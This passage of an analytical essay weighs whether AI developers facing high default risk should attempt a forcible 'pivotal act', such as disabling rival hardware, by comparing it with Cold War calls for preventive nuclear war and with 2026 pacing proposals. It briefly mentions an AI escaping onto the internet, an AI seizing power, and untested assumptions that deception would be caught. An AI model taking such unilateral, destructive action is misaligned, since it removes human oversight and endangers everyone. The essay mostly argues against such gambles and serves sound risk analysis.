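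These models cannot show which situation the United States and China are in. Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates, and that a state far behind might keep racing after the leader paused. They also leave out elections, rival agencies and everything else that stops a country from acting as a single decision-maker. The preemption paper describes states already in a race, each assuming that its rival will accelerate. If that assumption makes restraint irrational, an agreement should be easier to reach before the race is close, and harder once any developer has signaled that it might launch in desperation.

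### What the intention does to a company

Critch thought a company's intention to shut down rival projects by force would do harm even if the company never got the chance to act on it. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, he predicted that such a company would have to hire people willing to take a hostile attitude toward the rest of the world, and that other institutions would not want to work with them. As the company grew, employees would start to suspect colleagues with more conventional opinions of disloyalty to the plan. If the company did get a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could shut the company down or defend themselves.

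Competitors would hear about the plan as employees changed jobs. They would then have reason to fear an attack on their computers, and perhaps to fear for their own safety if the attack went wrong. They would also want to get a powerful AI first, so that their own ideas about safety prevailed. Critch expected both reactions to make everyone more desperate and willing to take risks. In a follow-up post, he pointed out that the head of the company might not feel safe either, because an employee willing to violate other companies' property for the greater good might one day sneak out with a thumb drive and use the AI against the boss.

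Critch gives no example of a company where this has happened, so these are predictions rather than findings. But they don't require anyone to be malicious or irrational, and the fear he describes also drives the states in the preemption model. He also worried about people at events who told him that a laboratory should "melt all the chip fabs" as soon as it had AGI, and then said they were joking. An outsider would have trouble telling them apart from people who meant it.

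Critch objects to AI companies taking on this job, but he accepts that somebody should do it. He thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse without a nuclear explosion, in case an AI escapes onto the internet or a country builds one recklessly. Several states and companies would share the work, in what he calls a pivotal process. This would be slower than a single act and need far more coordination. But the world would change gradually, nobody would have reason to fear a sudden seizure of power, and no laboratory would have to staff itself with people prepared to carry one out. Critch claims that this is safer and more practical than a single act, but does not predict that it will succeed.

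Yudkowsky's complaint that the proposal is vague about enforcement has some merit. He asked, for instance, who would control any drones sent to kill leaders who resisted, and whether a world authority with such powers would stay friendly to its citizens. Other commenters pointed out that software that could recognize a rogue AI would be so complex that the AI could probably hack it. They also pointed out that if a system in the United States detected a rogue AI in China or Russia, it might have to fire on that country, possibly because of a false alarm.

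These are good reasons to distrust the example, but a company acting alone would face most of the same problems. It too would need to deal with countries that rebuilt their chip factories, without treaties or courts to help. Yudkowsky later described how governments might enforce a halt. Katzke and Futerman quote his 2023 article in *Time*, which says countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. That proposal is alarming too, but governments could announce the rule in advance, so other countries would know how to avoid an attack.

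### How governments would see it

Christiano thinks governments would react more strongly than Yudkowsky expects. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argues that a company powerful enough to restrict everyone's access to computers could also dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see this as a threat to their existence, whatever the company said about its intentions. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world covertly, and how toxic the plan is. If he is right, a launch could fail for reasons unrelated to alignment, such as a government seizing the system or bombing the data center first. Developers who leave this out will overestimate their chance of success.

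Christiano also thinks ordinary policy is a better bet than a pivotal act. He agrees with Yudkowsky that preventing people from building powerful AI would take international coordination of a kind that has often failed, even when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to cheat was smaller. The response to COVID lowered his confidence that humanity would rise to the challenge. He accepts that success would be unusual by historical standards, but he thinks its probability is much higher than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of the chance of survival. He argues that preferring a pivotal act to policy would require extreme confidence about the details of government, and that Yudkowsky does not seem to know enough about them to justify it.

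Someone who puts the chance of survival near zero could answer that a policy victory would only gain time, which people would then waste. That position is consistent, but it is another pessimistic claim that needs its own support.

The argument for the gamble works only if politics is almost certain to fail. Suppose a pessimist thinks the world has a 1 percent chance of surviving without political help, and is considering the 5 percent plan. If there is an independent 4 percent chance that politics will remove the danger, the chance of surviving without a launch rises to about 5 percent (1 − 0.99 × 0.96), and the plan loses its advantage. For the gamble to make sense, the pessimist must therefore be more than about 96 percent sure that politics will fail.

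### What politics achieved in 2026

By the end of 2026 there was some evidence on this point. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. According to the statement, each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve AI. Karpf reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the heads of two rival companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, responded favorably.

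Two weeks later, on September 29, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Control standards and board reviews have deadlines in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

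The developers went further in November. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reported that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 employees to safety work. Amodei also proposed principles for legislation. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards.

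Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that by early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law.

The voluntary delays were also very short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, called Amodei's essay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough". Delaying one stage of one company's work by six weeks does not necessarily delay the whole field by six weeks, since other research continues.

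Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this wholly inadequate. Even if developers needed six more generations of models to reach the dangerous point, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would total only 84 days. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe thing is to stop. After the November essay, he thought 85 would have been a better figure than 50.

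Rivals may also doubt the motives of a company that asks everyone to slow down. Karpf points out that when Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. He accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but asks why the industry should regulate itself at all. A slowdown that keeps companies in their current positions benefits the leader, so companies that are behind have a reason to want government rules that bind everyone, or no rules.

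The record therefore suggests that institutions can be persuaded to care about AI risk. In 2022, one of Critch's commenters thought it was pointless to hand the problem to institutions that nobody could persuade to take it up. Four years later, company heads were asking for limits on their own products and the White House was setting deadlines for safety audits. These efforts may still fail, because AI has moved quickly too. One of Amodei's reasons for wanting a slowdown was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. If the time left is shrinking faster than governments are learning to act, a pessimist could have become more worried despite these responses.

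Without strong independent reasons, the events of 2026 still don't seem to justify being more than 96 percent sure that politics will fail. The best such reasons concern China. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States probably can't do it alone. Neither the accord nor Anthropic's delay binds any Chinese developer. Lifland proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Chinese negotiators would have little reason to believe in that pause if they knew that an American company was keeping an unverified system ready for a desperate launch.

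## Calls for preventive nuclear war against the Soviet Union

In the late 1940s, the United States had a dangerous new technology, a rival close behind, and little prospect of an agreement to control it. Some Americans and Britons argued that once the Soviet Union had the atomic bomb, a far worse war was nearly inevitable, so the West should fight first or at least threaten to. Like the argument for risky AI deployment, theirs started from a very high estimate of default risk, here the chance of nuclear war if the United States did not attack.

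These calls were for preventive war, which people often confuse with preemption. In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, the philosopher David Blitz cites the US Defense Department's definitions. A country starts a preventive war because it believes that conflict is inevitable, though not imminent, and that delay would add to the risk. It attacks preemptively because it has incontrovertible evidence that the enemy is about to strike. The strategist Colin Gray argues that most disputes about preemption have really been about prevention. Preemption requires good intelligence about the next few hours or days, whereas prevention requires a forecast that may cover decades.

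### A smaller war now or a larger one later

Time's *Background For War* (1950) set out the case for attacking, along with a reply to it. American superiority in atomic weapons would probably never be as great again, even if the United States kept making more bombs each month than the Soviet Union, because extra bombs hardly matter beyond a certain number. A stockpile of 500 could be as decisive as one of 50,000. Most military men believed the Soviets might soon have a couple of hundred bombs, enough to destroy the centers of American industry. Advocates of war asked why the country should wait for that to happen.

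The argument compares two death tolls. Let *E* be the number of people an early war would kill and *L* the number a later one would kill. Let *q* be the chance of the later war if the United States waits, and *x* the chance that it happens anyway, even after an early war. Attacking leads to fewer expected deaths when

*E* + *xL* < *qL*

or, dividing by *L*, when *q* is greater than *E*/*L* + *x*. The table applies this to some invented figures, with a later war that would kill 200 million people.

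| Result of attacking now | Deaths in the early war | Chance of the later war anyway | Chance of a later war needed to justify attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, decisive victory | 10 million | 0% | 5% |
| Long war in Europe, then lasting peace | 60 million | 0% | 30% |
| Long war in Europe, then Soviet recovery | 60 million | 30% | 60% |
| Very destructive war, then Soviet recovery | 100 million | 50% | 100% |

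For someone who expected a quick and decisive victory, a 5 percent chance of a later war would have been enough to justify attacking. If the early war was likely to be long and settle little, even the certainty of a later one might not justify it. The case for attacking therefore depended as much on what atomic bombs could achieve in 1948 or 1950 as on the default risk of a later war.

Advocates of preventive war accepted a certain disaster to avoid a possible one they thought would be much larger. The gamble of deploying a risky AI is different because it makes sense only if doom is almost certain by default.

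### Russell's threats

The most surprising advocate was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, a famous opponent of the First World War. He had never opposed all wars, and he supported the one against Hitler. After 1945 he thought that only a world government with its own armed forces could prevent a nuclear war, and that the Soviet Union was the main obstacle to it.

Russell put his bleakest view in a letter to a friend, Gamel Brenan, which the Bertrand Russell Research Centre dates to September 1, 1945. He wrote that the world could be saved only if America made war on Russia within two years and used the atomic bomb to establish a world empire. He added that he "should not dream of advocating" this. Seven weeks later, he came closer to advocating it in a magazine article. He wrote that if the Soviet Union had time to consider joining a Western-led confederation and still refused, war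 would be justified, and "a casus belli would not be difficult to find".

Over the next three years, Russell mostly called for threats. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Russell wanted the West to threaten war if the Soviets kept refusing. In a speech in Amsterdam in October 1947, reported by the New Zealand news agency N.Z.P.A., he said he feared that if war came after Russia had a store of atomic bombs, Russian troops would occupy the western part of the Continent and America would bomb it, while Russia bombed Britain. The next month, according to Stephen Hayhurst, he told Albert Einstein that the only hope of peace, "and that a slender one", lay in frightening Russia.

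The statement that caused Bertrand Russell the most trouble came in November 1948, when he answered questions after a talk at Westminster School in London. He said that if Russia's aggressive policy continued, the West could fight before Russia had atomic bombs and win fairly quickly, fight afterward and win only after frightful carnage, or submit. He dismissed submission as unthinkable and said the choice between the other two seemed clear to him. Nigel Lawson, a student in the audience who later became Britain's finance minister, remembered this as a call for a nuclear strike on humanitarian grounds.

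Blitz thinks Lawson forgot that Russell's three possibilities applied only if Soviet policy did not change. Earlier in the talk, Russell had described the outcome he preferred, in which a stronger Western alliance convinced the Russians that they could not win a war. Blitz therefore concludes that Russell publicly advocated threatening war to prevent it, but never an unconditional attack.

A person could consistently favor threatening an attack and oppose carrying one out immediately. Suppose that attacking now would kill 60 million people and bring lasting peace, and that waiting carries a 20 percent chance of a war that would kill 200 million. Waiting would then lead to 40 million deaths on average, fewer than attacking now. But a threat with an even chance of working would lead to war only half the time, for an average of 30 million deaths, fewer than waiting.

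If the threat failed, carrying it out would kill 60 million people, while backing down would lead to 40 million deaths on average. The West would therefore have good reason to back down, and the Soviets might guess this. Blitz cites the philosopher R. M. Hare's argument that making a threat can have the best expected results even when carrying it out would not. But Russell did not want to rely on a bluff. He said in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

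The threat in this example is worth making only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of working, and Russell's own forecasts were gloomier. In May 1948 he wrote to Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist in Berkeley, California, that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. He thought war would be worthwhile even if western Europe were "lost to civilization for centuries", though he hoped he was wrong about the Russians. A threat with almost no chance of working leads to nearly as many deaths as an attack. Blitz seems to be right about what Russell said in public, but on Russell's private estimate there was little practical difference between threatening war and attacking.

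### Russell's later accounts

Russell's accounts of what he had said became less reliable with age. Soon after the Westminster talk he wrote to *The Observer* that he had not urged immediate war, only that the democracies should be ready to use force and should make this clear to Russia. This was broadly accurate but did not satisfy his critics. In November 1950, as Bone recounts, the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 to condemn his statements on preventive war and called them incompatible with being its president. The next month, in his Nobel Prize speech, Russell joked that anyone who advocated a preventive war should have to spend two hours a day with mechanical sharks.

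In a letter to *The Nation* in the 1950s, Russell called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war a "Communist invention". But when John Freeman asked him in a 1959 BBC interview whether he had advocated a preventive war against the Soviet Union, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it" (quoted in The Spectator, 1996). He then described a policy of pressure, with war as a last resort. When a listener pointed out the apparent contradiction, Russell accepted it and said he had completely forgotten ever favoring such threats. His autobiography repeated this and added that he had given the advice casually, without any real hope that anyone would follow it.

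Russell's biographers Ronald Clark and Ray Monk thought he was trying to hide an embarrassing episode. Blitz thinks that years of criticism had worn him down until he stopped distinguishing between the two policies. His claim to have forgotten is hard to accept at face value, since he had called for threats in many speeches and articles and had acknowledged doing so several times during the 1950s. But he was also willing to admit to more than he had publicly advocated, which confusion explains better than a cover-up does.

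### "Why not today?"

The mathematician John von Neumann, who worked on the atomic bomb and helped found game theory, apparently went further than Russell. The main evidence is Clay Blair's obituary of him in *Life*, *Passing of a Great Mind* (1957). According to Blair, von Neumann urged the United States after the Second World War to build more powerful atomic weapons at once and use them before the Soviets could develop their own. He thought world government was inevitable but could not come about while Soviet communism dominated half the globe. Blair wrote that by 1950 von Neumann was saying, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

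Blair names nobody who heard this, and his article appeared after von Neumann's death, seven years after the date it gives for the remark. Many people know the quotation from William Poundstone's book *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Blitz traces it from there through an earlier biography by Steve Heims to Blair's article in *Life*. An *American Heritage* notice of Poundstone's book misdates the *Life* article to 1950, which makes the quotation look like a contemporary report. Von Neumann may well have said something similar, but the exact words are secondhand at best.

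If the date of the remark is right, his reasons had changed. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, so an attack in 1950 could no longer stop it from becoming a nuclear power. It could only exploit an American lead that was shrinking. (The historian Marc Trachtenberg called an article on this period "A 'Wasting Asset'".)

Waiting might still have been sensible. Suppose an attack this year would kill 60 million people and an attack next year would kill 72 million, because the Soviets will have more bombs by then. Leaving aside the risk of war in the meantime, waiting is better if there is more than a one-in-six chance that the attack will prove unnecessary (5/6 × 72 is 60). Someone who is certain of war has no reason to wait at all. *Life* attributes that certainty to von Neumann, reporting that he told people that with the Russians the question was not whether but when.

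### Officials who favored war

Some senior officials also called for preventive war. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech in Boston that the United States should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The government disowned the speech. Soon afterward General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, removed him from his post.

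*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) uses military records to show that Matthews and Anderson were unusual mainly in calling for preventive war publicly. Anderson was the main author of a 1947 government report on the bombing of Japan. The report argued that building a military force intended for America's destruction is an overt act of war, so destroying that force first is defense rather than aggression. By this reasoning, almost any preventive war counts as self-defense if the attacker feels sure that the enemy's weapons are meant to destroy it.

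Later that year, a board evaluating the atomic tests at Bikini also advised the United States to revise its traditional ideas about what counts as aggression and be prepared to take the offensive before a potential enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider this. They bracketed the relevant paragraphs in the report they sent him and noted that the decision was political. President Truman never adopted the policy, and wrote in his memoirs that it was foolish to think war could stop war.

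Gentile also quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who recalled that preventive war had been a live issue, at least before 1950, for "a very small but earnest minority" of Americans. The minority included a member of the administration and several senior officers. Their view came from a theory of air power in which the only good defense against bombers was to destroy them on the ground.

### What opponents disputed

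Opponents doubted that an attack would work. In May 1949 a military committee estimated that a U.S. atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would not much weaken the public's will to fight, and might even unify the country. Holloway's blunter summary of the finding is that the bombing would not defeat the Soviet Union.

The fullest official rejection of preventive war is in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a secret review of American strategy from April 1950. It considered four options: continuing current policy, withdrawing from Europe and Asia, going to war, and building up Western strength much faster. *NSC 68* accepted that the United States could strike a powerful atomic blow, but estimated that the Kremlin would not surrender and could still overrun most or all of Europe and Asia. A long struggle would follow, in which many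 of the people and institutions the war was meant to protect would perish. This forecast corresponds to one of the lower rows of the table.

*NSC 68* also objected to preventive war on moral grounds. A surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, who would doubt that the war was just or that their government had tried every peaceful alternative. This reaction would be even more common in western Europe, especially after a Soviet occupation. The objection was partly practical, because a victor distrusted by its own allies would struggle to create a stable order afterward and might have to fight the war again in some form. *NSC 68* allowed one exception, a preemptive counterattack against a blow that was demonstrably on its way or about to fall.

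According to *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the Defense Department, the most important reason the United States never used its nuclear monopoly was probably a strong moral aversion to starting wars. If so, showing that an attack would reduce total deaths would not have settled the matter. Many people think it is worse to kill ten million people than to fail to prevent a war that might kill more, especially when the ten million would include civilians who had no say in their government's actions.

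*NSC 68* agreed that the American advantage was shrinking. It predicted that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to deliver a very heavy surprise atomic attack. But it argued that a rapid military build-up could delay this date and allow more time for the Soviet system to change. The advocates of preventive war treated the date as fixed and considered only what to do before then. If the West could postpone it without a war, the case for attacking at once was much weaker.

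Other critics thought war was less likely than the advocates did. The American diplomat George Kennan argued in 1947 that Soviet leaders believed communism would eventually triumph, so they had no ideological reason to hurry. He proposed to contain Soviet expansion patiently until the system changed. He also warned that threats could make it too damaging for Soviet leaders to back down, even if they thought it sensible. Blitz regrets that Russell never answered Kennan, who had offered an alternative to both appeasement and threats of war.

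*NSC 68* held, as did many advocates of war, that the two systems could not live together in peace. Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, thinks this never made sense, because each side would have liked to spread its system but neither would risk a war to take over the other's half of Europe. In his view, the real danger was Soviet fear that West Germany would become too strong and too independent. Diplomats could negotiate over Germany's weapons and status, but hardly over a supposedly inevitable clash between two world orders. Trachtenberg was writing after the Cold War had ended, but an estimate of near-certain war should have rested on some account of how the war would start, and this one probably had the cause wrong.

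### What the absence of war shows

The war that Russell and von Neumann expected never came. In an April 1948 article, Russell listed six possible futures and wrote that he expected a war. He preferred a lasting division of the world into two blocs but thought it unlikely, and he considered a Russian return to capitalism highly improbable. As Blitz points out, the world stayed divided for about four decades, and then Soviet communism collapsed.

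The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, which is good evidence against the view that one was nearly certain. Suppose one observer in 1949 put the chance of a nuclear war before the end of the Cold War at 95 percent, and another put it at 20 percent. The actual outcome was 16 times as likely on the second view (80 percent versus 5 percent). A reader who had thought the two observers equally credible should afterward give the pessimist only about a 6 percent chance of having been right.

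The absence of a nuclear war is poor evidence that the risk was low. Peace would have been only 1.8 times as likely if the risk was 10 percent than if it was 50 percent, so a reader who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely would still give the higher one a 36 percent chance of being correct. At a risk of 10 percent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for the 42 years between the first Soviet test in 1949 and the end of the Soviet Union in 1991 would have been about 1 percent, which makes a risk that high hard to believe. At 2 percent a year, the chance would have been 43 percent. War would then have been more likely than not, but nobody could confidently rule out a risk of that size from the fact of survival alone.

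The near misses suggest that the risk was substantial at times. In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* argues that this was the last real threat of a thermonuclear war, and that American alarm since then has been out of proportion to the danger. But Stanislav Petrov had to judge a false alarm 21 years later. If the Cold War included three crises that each had a one-in-five chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of at least one war was 49 percent. People who lived through all three without a war would have seen the same peace as if the danger had been small.

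Some evidence points the other way. A study of interviews with former Soviet defense officials, published by the National Security Archive and covering 1965 to 1985, found that Soviet leaders recognized nuclear war as a catastrophe even while they supported preparations to fight one. Leaders who fear a war have a reason to look for ways out of a crisis, although fear does not protect them from false alarms. Former officials might also want to make their leaders look more responsible than they were.

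Despite this evidence, the advocates' argument could still hold on its most favorable assumptions. If the chance of a later war was 30 or 40 percent, and an early war would have been quick and decisive, attacking would have reduced expected deaths, even though no later war occurred. The strongest objection is that the military's own studies gave little reason to expect a quick victory. For a long war followed by a Soviet recovery, the required risk in the table is 60 percent or more, which the advocates could defend only by assuming that a later war was almost inevitable.

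Historians cannot rerun the Cold War to find out how likely war was. *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy* (Gavin, 2019) describes how hard it is to write the history of something that never happened, and how frustrated policymakers become when they want lessons from historians whose work teaches them to embrace uncertainty. If the United States had bombed the Soviet Union in 1948, its leaders could have claimed that they had saved the world from a worse war, and nobody could have shown that the next four decades would have passed without one. Because the United States waited, people learned that the war was not inevitable.

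### Two races against rivals who had stopped

A mistaken estimate of a rival can cause harm even when nobody attacks. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) describes two cases where capable, well-meaning people sped up a dangerous technology because they thought a totalitarian enemy was ahead or close behind.

In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard helped persuade Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American effort that became the Manhattan Project. But Germany decided against a comparable project in 1942, so it was not competing with the Manhattan Project for most of the project's existence.

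Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research group that advised the US military, had a similar experience in the late 1950s. He and his colleagues believed that the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles much faster than the United States. He wrote in a memoir that they thought they were "again in a desperate race with a powerful, totalitarian opponent" (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). This supposed missile gap helped drive an American build-up between 1957 and 1962, although the Soviets had decided in 1958 against a large build-up. Belfield reports that both Einstein and Ellsberg later called their part in these races the greatest mistake of their lives.

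Starting to build a bomb in 1939 was nevertheless reasonable. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission, nobody outside Germany knew what its government would do with it, and a world in which only Hitler had the bomb would have been terrible. The *Bulletin* article accepts that some races are real, and it recommends gathering as much intelligence as possible about a rival's abilities and intentions and assessing it soberly. Continuing to build the bomb after better intelligence arrived was less defensible. By late 1944 it was fairly clear that Germany had no serious bomb project, but Joseph Rotblat was one of very few scientists who left Los Alamos for that reason.

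Belfield chose these two cases as warnings, so they don't show that people usually overestimate their rivals. Americans also underestimated the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb sooner than most of them expected. In the race models, each state speeds up because it expects its rival to do the same. In these two cases, overestimates were enough to keep the Americans going while they didn't know their rival had stopped. They could have halted either program when they found out, but a preventive war in 1948 would have left them no such opportunity.

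## Why some pessimists refuse desperate gambles

Someone can be as certain of doom as von Neumann reportedly was of war and still refuse to gamble. In a LessWrong post on April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky argued against desperate plans and announced that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, so people should help it die with slightly more dignity.

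The date left readers unsure how seriously to take the post. At the end, an imaginary reader asks whether it is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!", then calls it a preview of what he might need to say later. A colleague at MIRI later explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares approved, that only the title and that answer were jokes. The rest honestly stated Yudkowsky's views, although he was speaking loosely when he put the chance of survival at 0 percent.

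The colleague added that MIRI had not given up and that its researchers did not all agree with Yudkowsky. Five of them had answered a survey a year earlier and put the risk from AI at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent. If these were default risks, three of the five would reject the 5 percent plan on the arithmetic alone, and the other two would need another reason to reject it.

### Counting in log odds

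Yudkowsky measures dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and each doubling of them adds one bit on a base-2 logarithmic scale. The table starts from a 0.1 percent chance of survival.

| Bits gained | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 15 | 97% |

The first bit raises the chance of survival by only a tenth of a percentage point, but the tenth raises it by about 17 points and can't be reached without the first nine. Yudkowsky did not expect people to gain enough bits to survive, but he hoped that counting in bits would keep them working when each project on its own seemed to leave the chance of survival at zero.

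This scale does not rule out the gamble, because for a single decision, anything that raises the chance of survival also raises the log odds. Going from a 1 percent chance to 5 percent adds about 2.4 bits, so a plan with a 5 percent chance of survival would be very dignified if the estimate were right.

The two measures can give different answers if someone calculates the bits separately for each possible world and then averages them. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that we live in a hard world, where a plan raises the chance of survival from 0.01 to 0.02 percent, and a 10 percent chance that we live in an easier one, where it lowers the chance from 80 to 70 percent. The plan gains 0.8 bits on average, yet it lowers the overall chance of survival by about one percentage point. A pessimist who counts in bits should therefore calculate them from the overall chance of survival, because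 averaging them across worlds gives too much weight to tiny improvements in nearly hopeless ones.

### Yudkowsky's case against clever schemes

Yudkowsky explains why he refuses desperate plans in his answer to another imaginary reader, who has a clever scheme for saving the world. Strong arguments suggest that the scheme is doomed, but the reader proposes to act as if it will work, because if those arguments are right, everyone will die regardless.

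Yudkowsky's first objection is that someone who gambles on a convenient assumption has stopped planning for the real world. People who do this rarely make only one such assumption. Each time they meet another unpleasant fact, they say that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false. Yudkowsky says that if there were a good argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it only once. A team might assume in turn that its training method worked, that its tests would have caught any deception, that no government will interfere, that the system can disable every rival and that nobody will rebuild. If each assumption has a 20 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, all five hold about once in 3,000 times.

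If a choice matters only in unlikely worlds, it is reasonable to decide based on those worlds. But it is a mistake to count only the worlds where the scheme works and ignore those where it fails and people would have survived without it.

He next objects to the estimate of success. He writes that in a complicated and untested field, a scheme that looks 40 percent likely to work has no chance in practice. Zero is an exaggeration, and it doesn't fit well with his remark that a scheme he thought certain to work might really have even odds, since halving a 40 percent estimate would leave 20 percent. Perhaps he means that someone who can already see several ways for a plan to fail has probably missed many more.

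But a general discount for optimism is not enough to reject the gamble when the default looks so bad. If the default risk is 99 percent, a plan's estimated 40 percent chance of success would have to be more than forty times too high before waiting became the better choice. Yudkowsky expects doom with even greater certainty, so an even smaller chance of success would favor launching. To refuse, he has to believe that the launch is less likely to save the world than whatever might save it without one.

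His other two objections help with this. He argues that desperate schemes usually do harm, because the people who devise them tend to dismiss counterarguments by saying that everyone is doomed anyway. He also argues that such schemes take people and money away from work by those who accept how bad the situation is. He thinks that work matters because, in the scenarios where he imagines humanity surviving, people kept facing the facts until something turned out better than their theories predicted, and they were then in a position to use it.

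Yudkowsky and his colleagues call such a surprise a miracle, meaning good news that contradicts their picture of the problem. Nobody can predict what it will be, so they try to prepare for many possibilities. In late 2021 Yudkowsky said he would like a setup for running large, closed machine learning projects with trustworthy people, because any world that got a miracle would probably need one. A colleague recommended resolving major disagreements between researchers and building teams that could run good experiments at short notice.

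A team that can't think of any way for the world to survive without a launch may put the chance of that at zero, but the world could also survive in a way nobody has thought of. If the chance of that is 6 percent, a launch with a 5 percent chance of success is worse than waiting. Yudkowsky would put the chance far below 6 percent, since he expects more bad surprises than good ones. But he also thinks a launch would almost certainly fail, and a failed launch would leave nobody to take advantage of a good surprise.

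He also refuses to give up his ethics for a plan that will fail. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure", he writes, so he considers himself relatively safe to be around while the world is ending. He warns readers not to take this as a promise never to do anything extreme. His refusal holds as long as he believes no extreme act would work. His later statement about the risk he would tolerate for a pivotal act is consistent with this refusal, because it concerned a system that somebody had good reason to trust.

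In the post, Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that pessimism might be dangerous. His imaginary reader asks whether it is unwise to speak so plainly when "fools may be driven to desperation". Yudkowsky replies that he had tried for a while not to panic people and it hadn't particularly worked. He also thinks that lying about the danger would prevent well-meaning people from trusting and coordinating with one another. That is a good reason for honesty, but a reader could still accept his estimate of doom and ignore his advice about how to behave.

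### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish thought the advice was sound but found the slogan "dying with dignity" depressing. When he searched for the phrase, most of the results were about terminally ill patients ending their lives. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), he replaced it with a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A good player who is losing badly looks for "outs", the few draws that could still win the game, and plays as if one of them will come, because limiting the damage gains little.

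This sounds much more like a case for the gamble, since the player stakes everything on a card that probably won't come. Ladish tried to prevent that reading by writing that people have to find a real out before they can play to it, and that someone without one should spend the time looking instead of settling for the closest thing available. He responded to the worry that his phrase might encourage crazy or violent acts by saying that most such plans are really dumb and unlikely to work.

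He did think it legitimate to choose one thing that must go right and work on it, even if the other parts of the plan will probably never be in place. This is sensible for research, where someone who spends three years on a method nobody uses has lost only those three years. Launching a system on the same reasoning could kill everyone, so the slogan is much safer as advice about what to study than about what to deploy.

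Several readers were not reassured. One pointed out that Magic players know which cards are in their deck, whereas nobody knows all of humanity's outs, so people who play to the one they can see may destroy other outs without noticing. Another imagined a hundred people following the advice separately and undermining one another's efforts. A third worried that the slogan could do net harm even if it improved most readers' behavior, because it is much easier to invent a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem.

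Ladish agreed that this was a legitimate concern but said people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, citing Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. This is less comforting when the gambler is an AI company, which would already have to be extremely competent to make the attempt.

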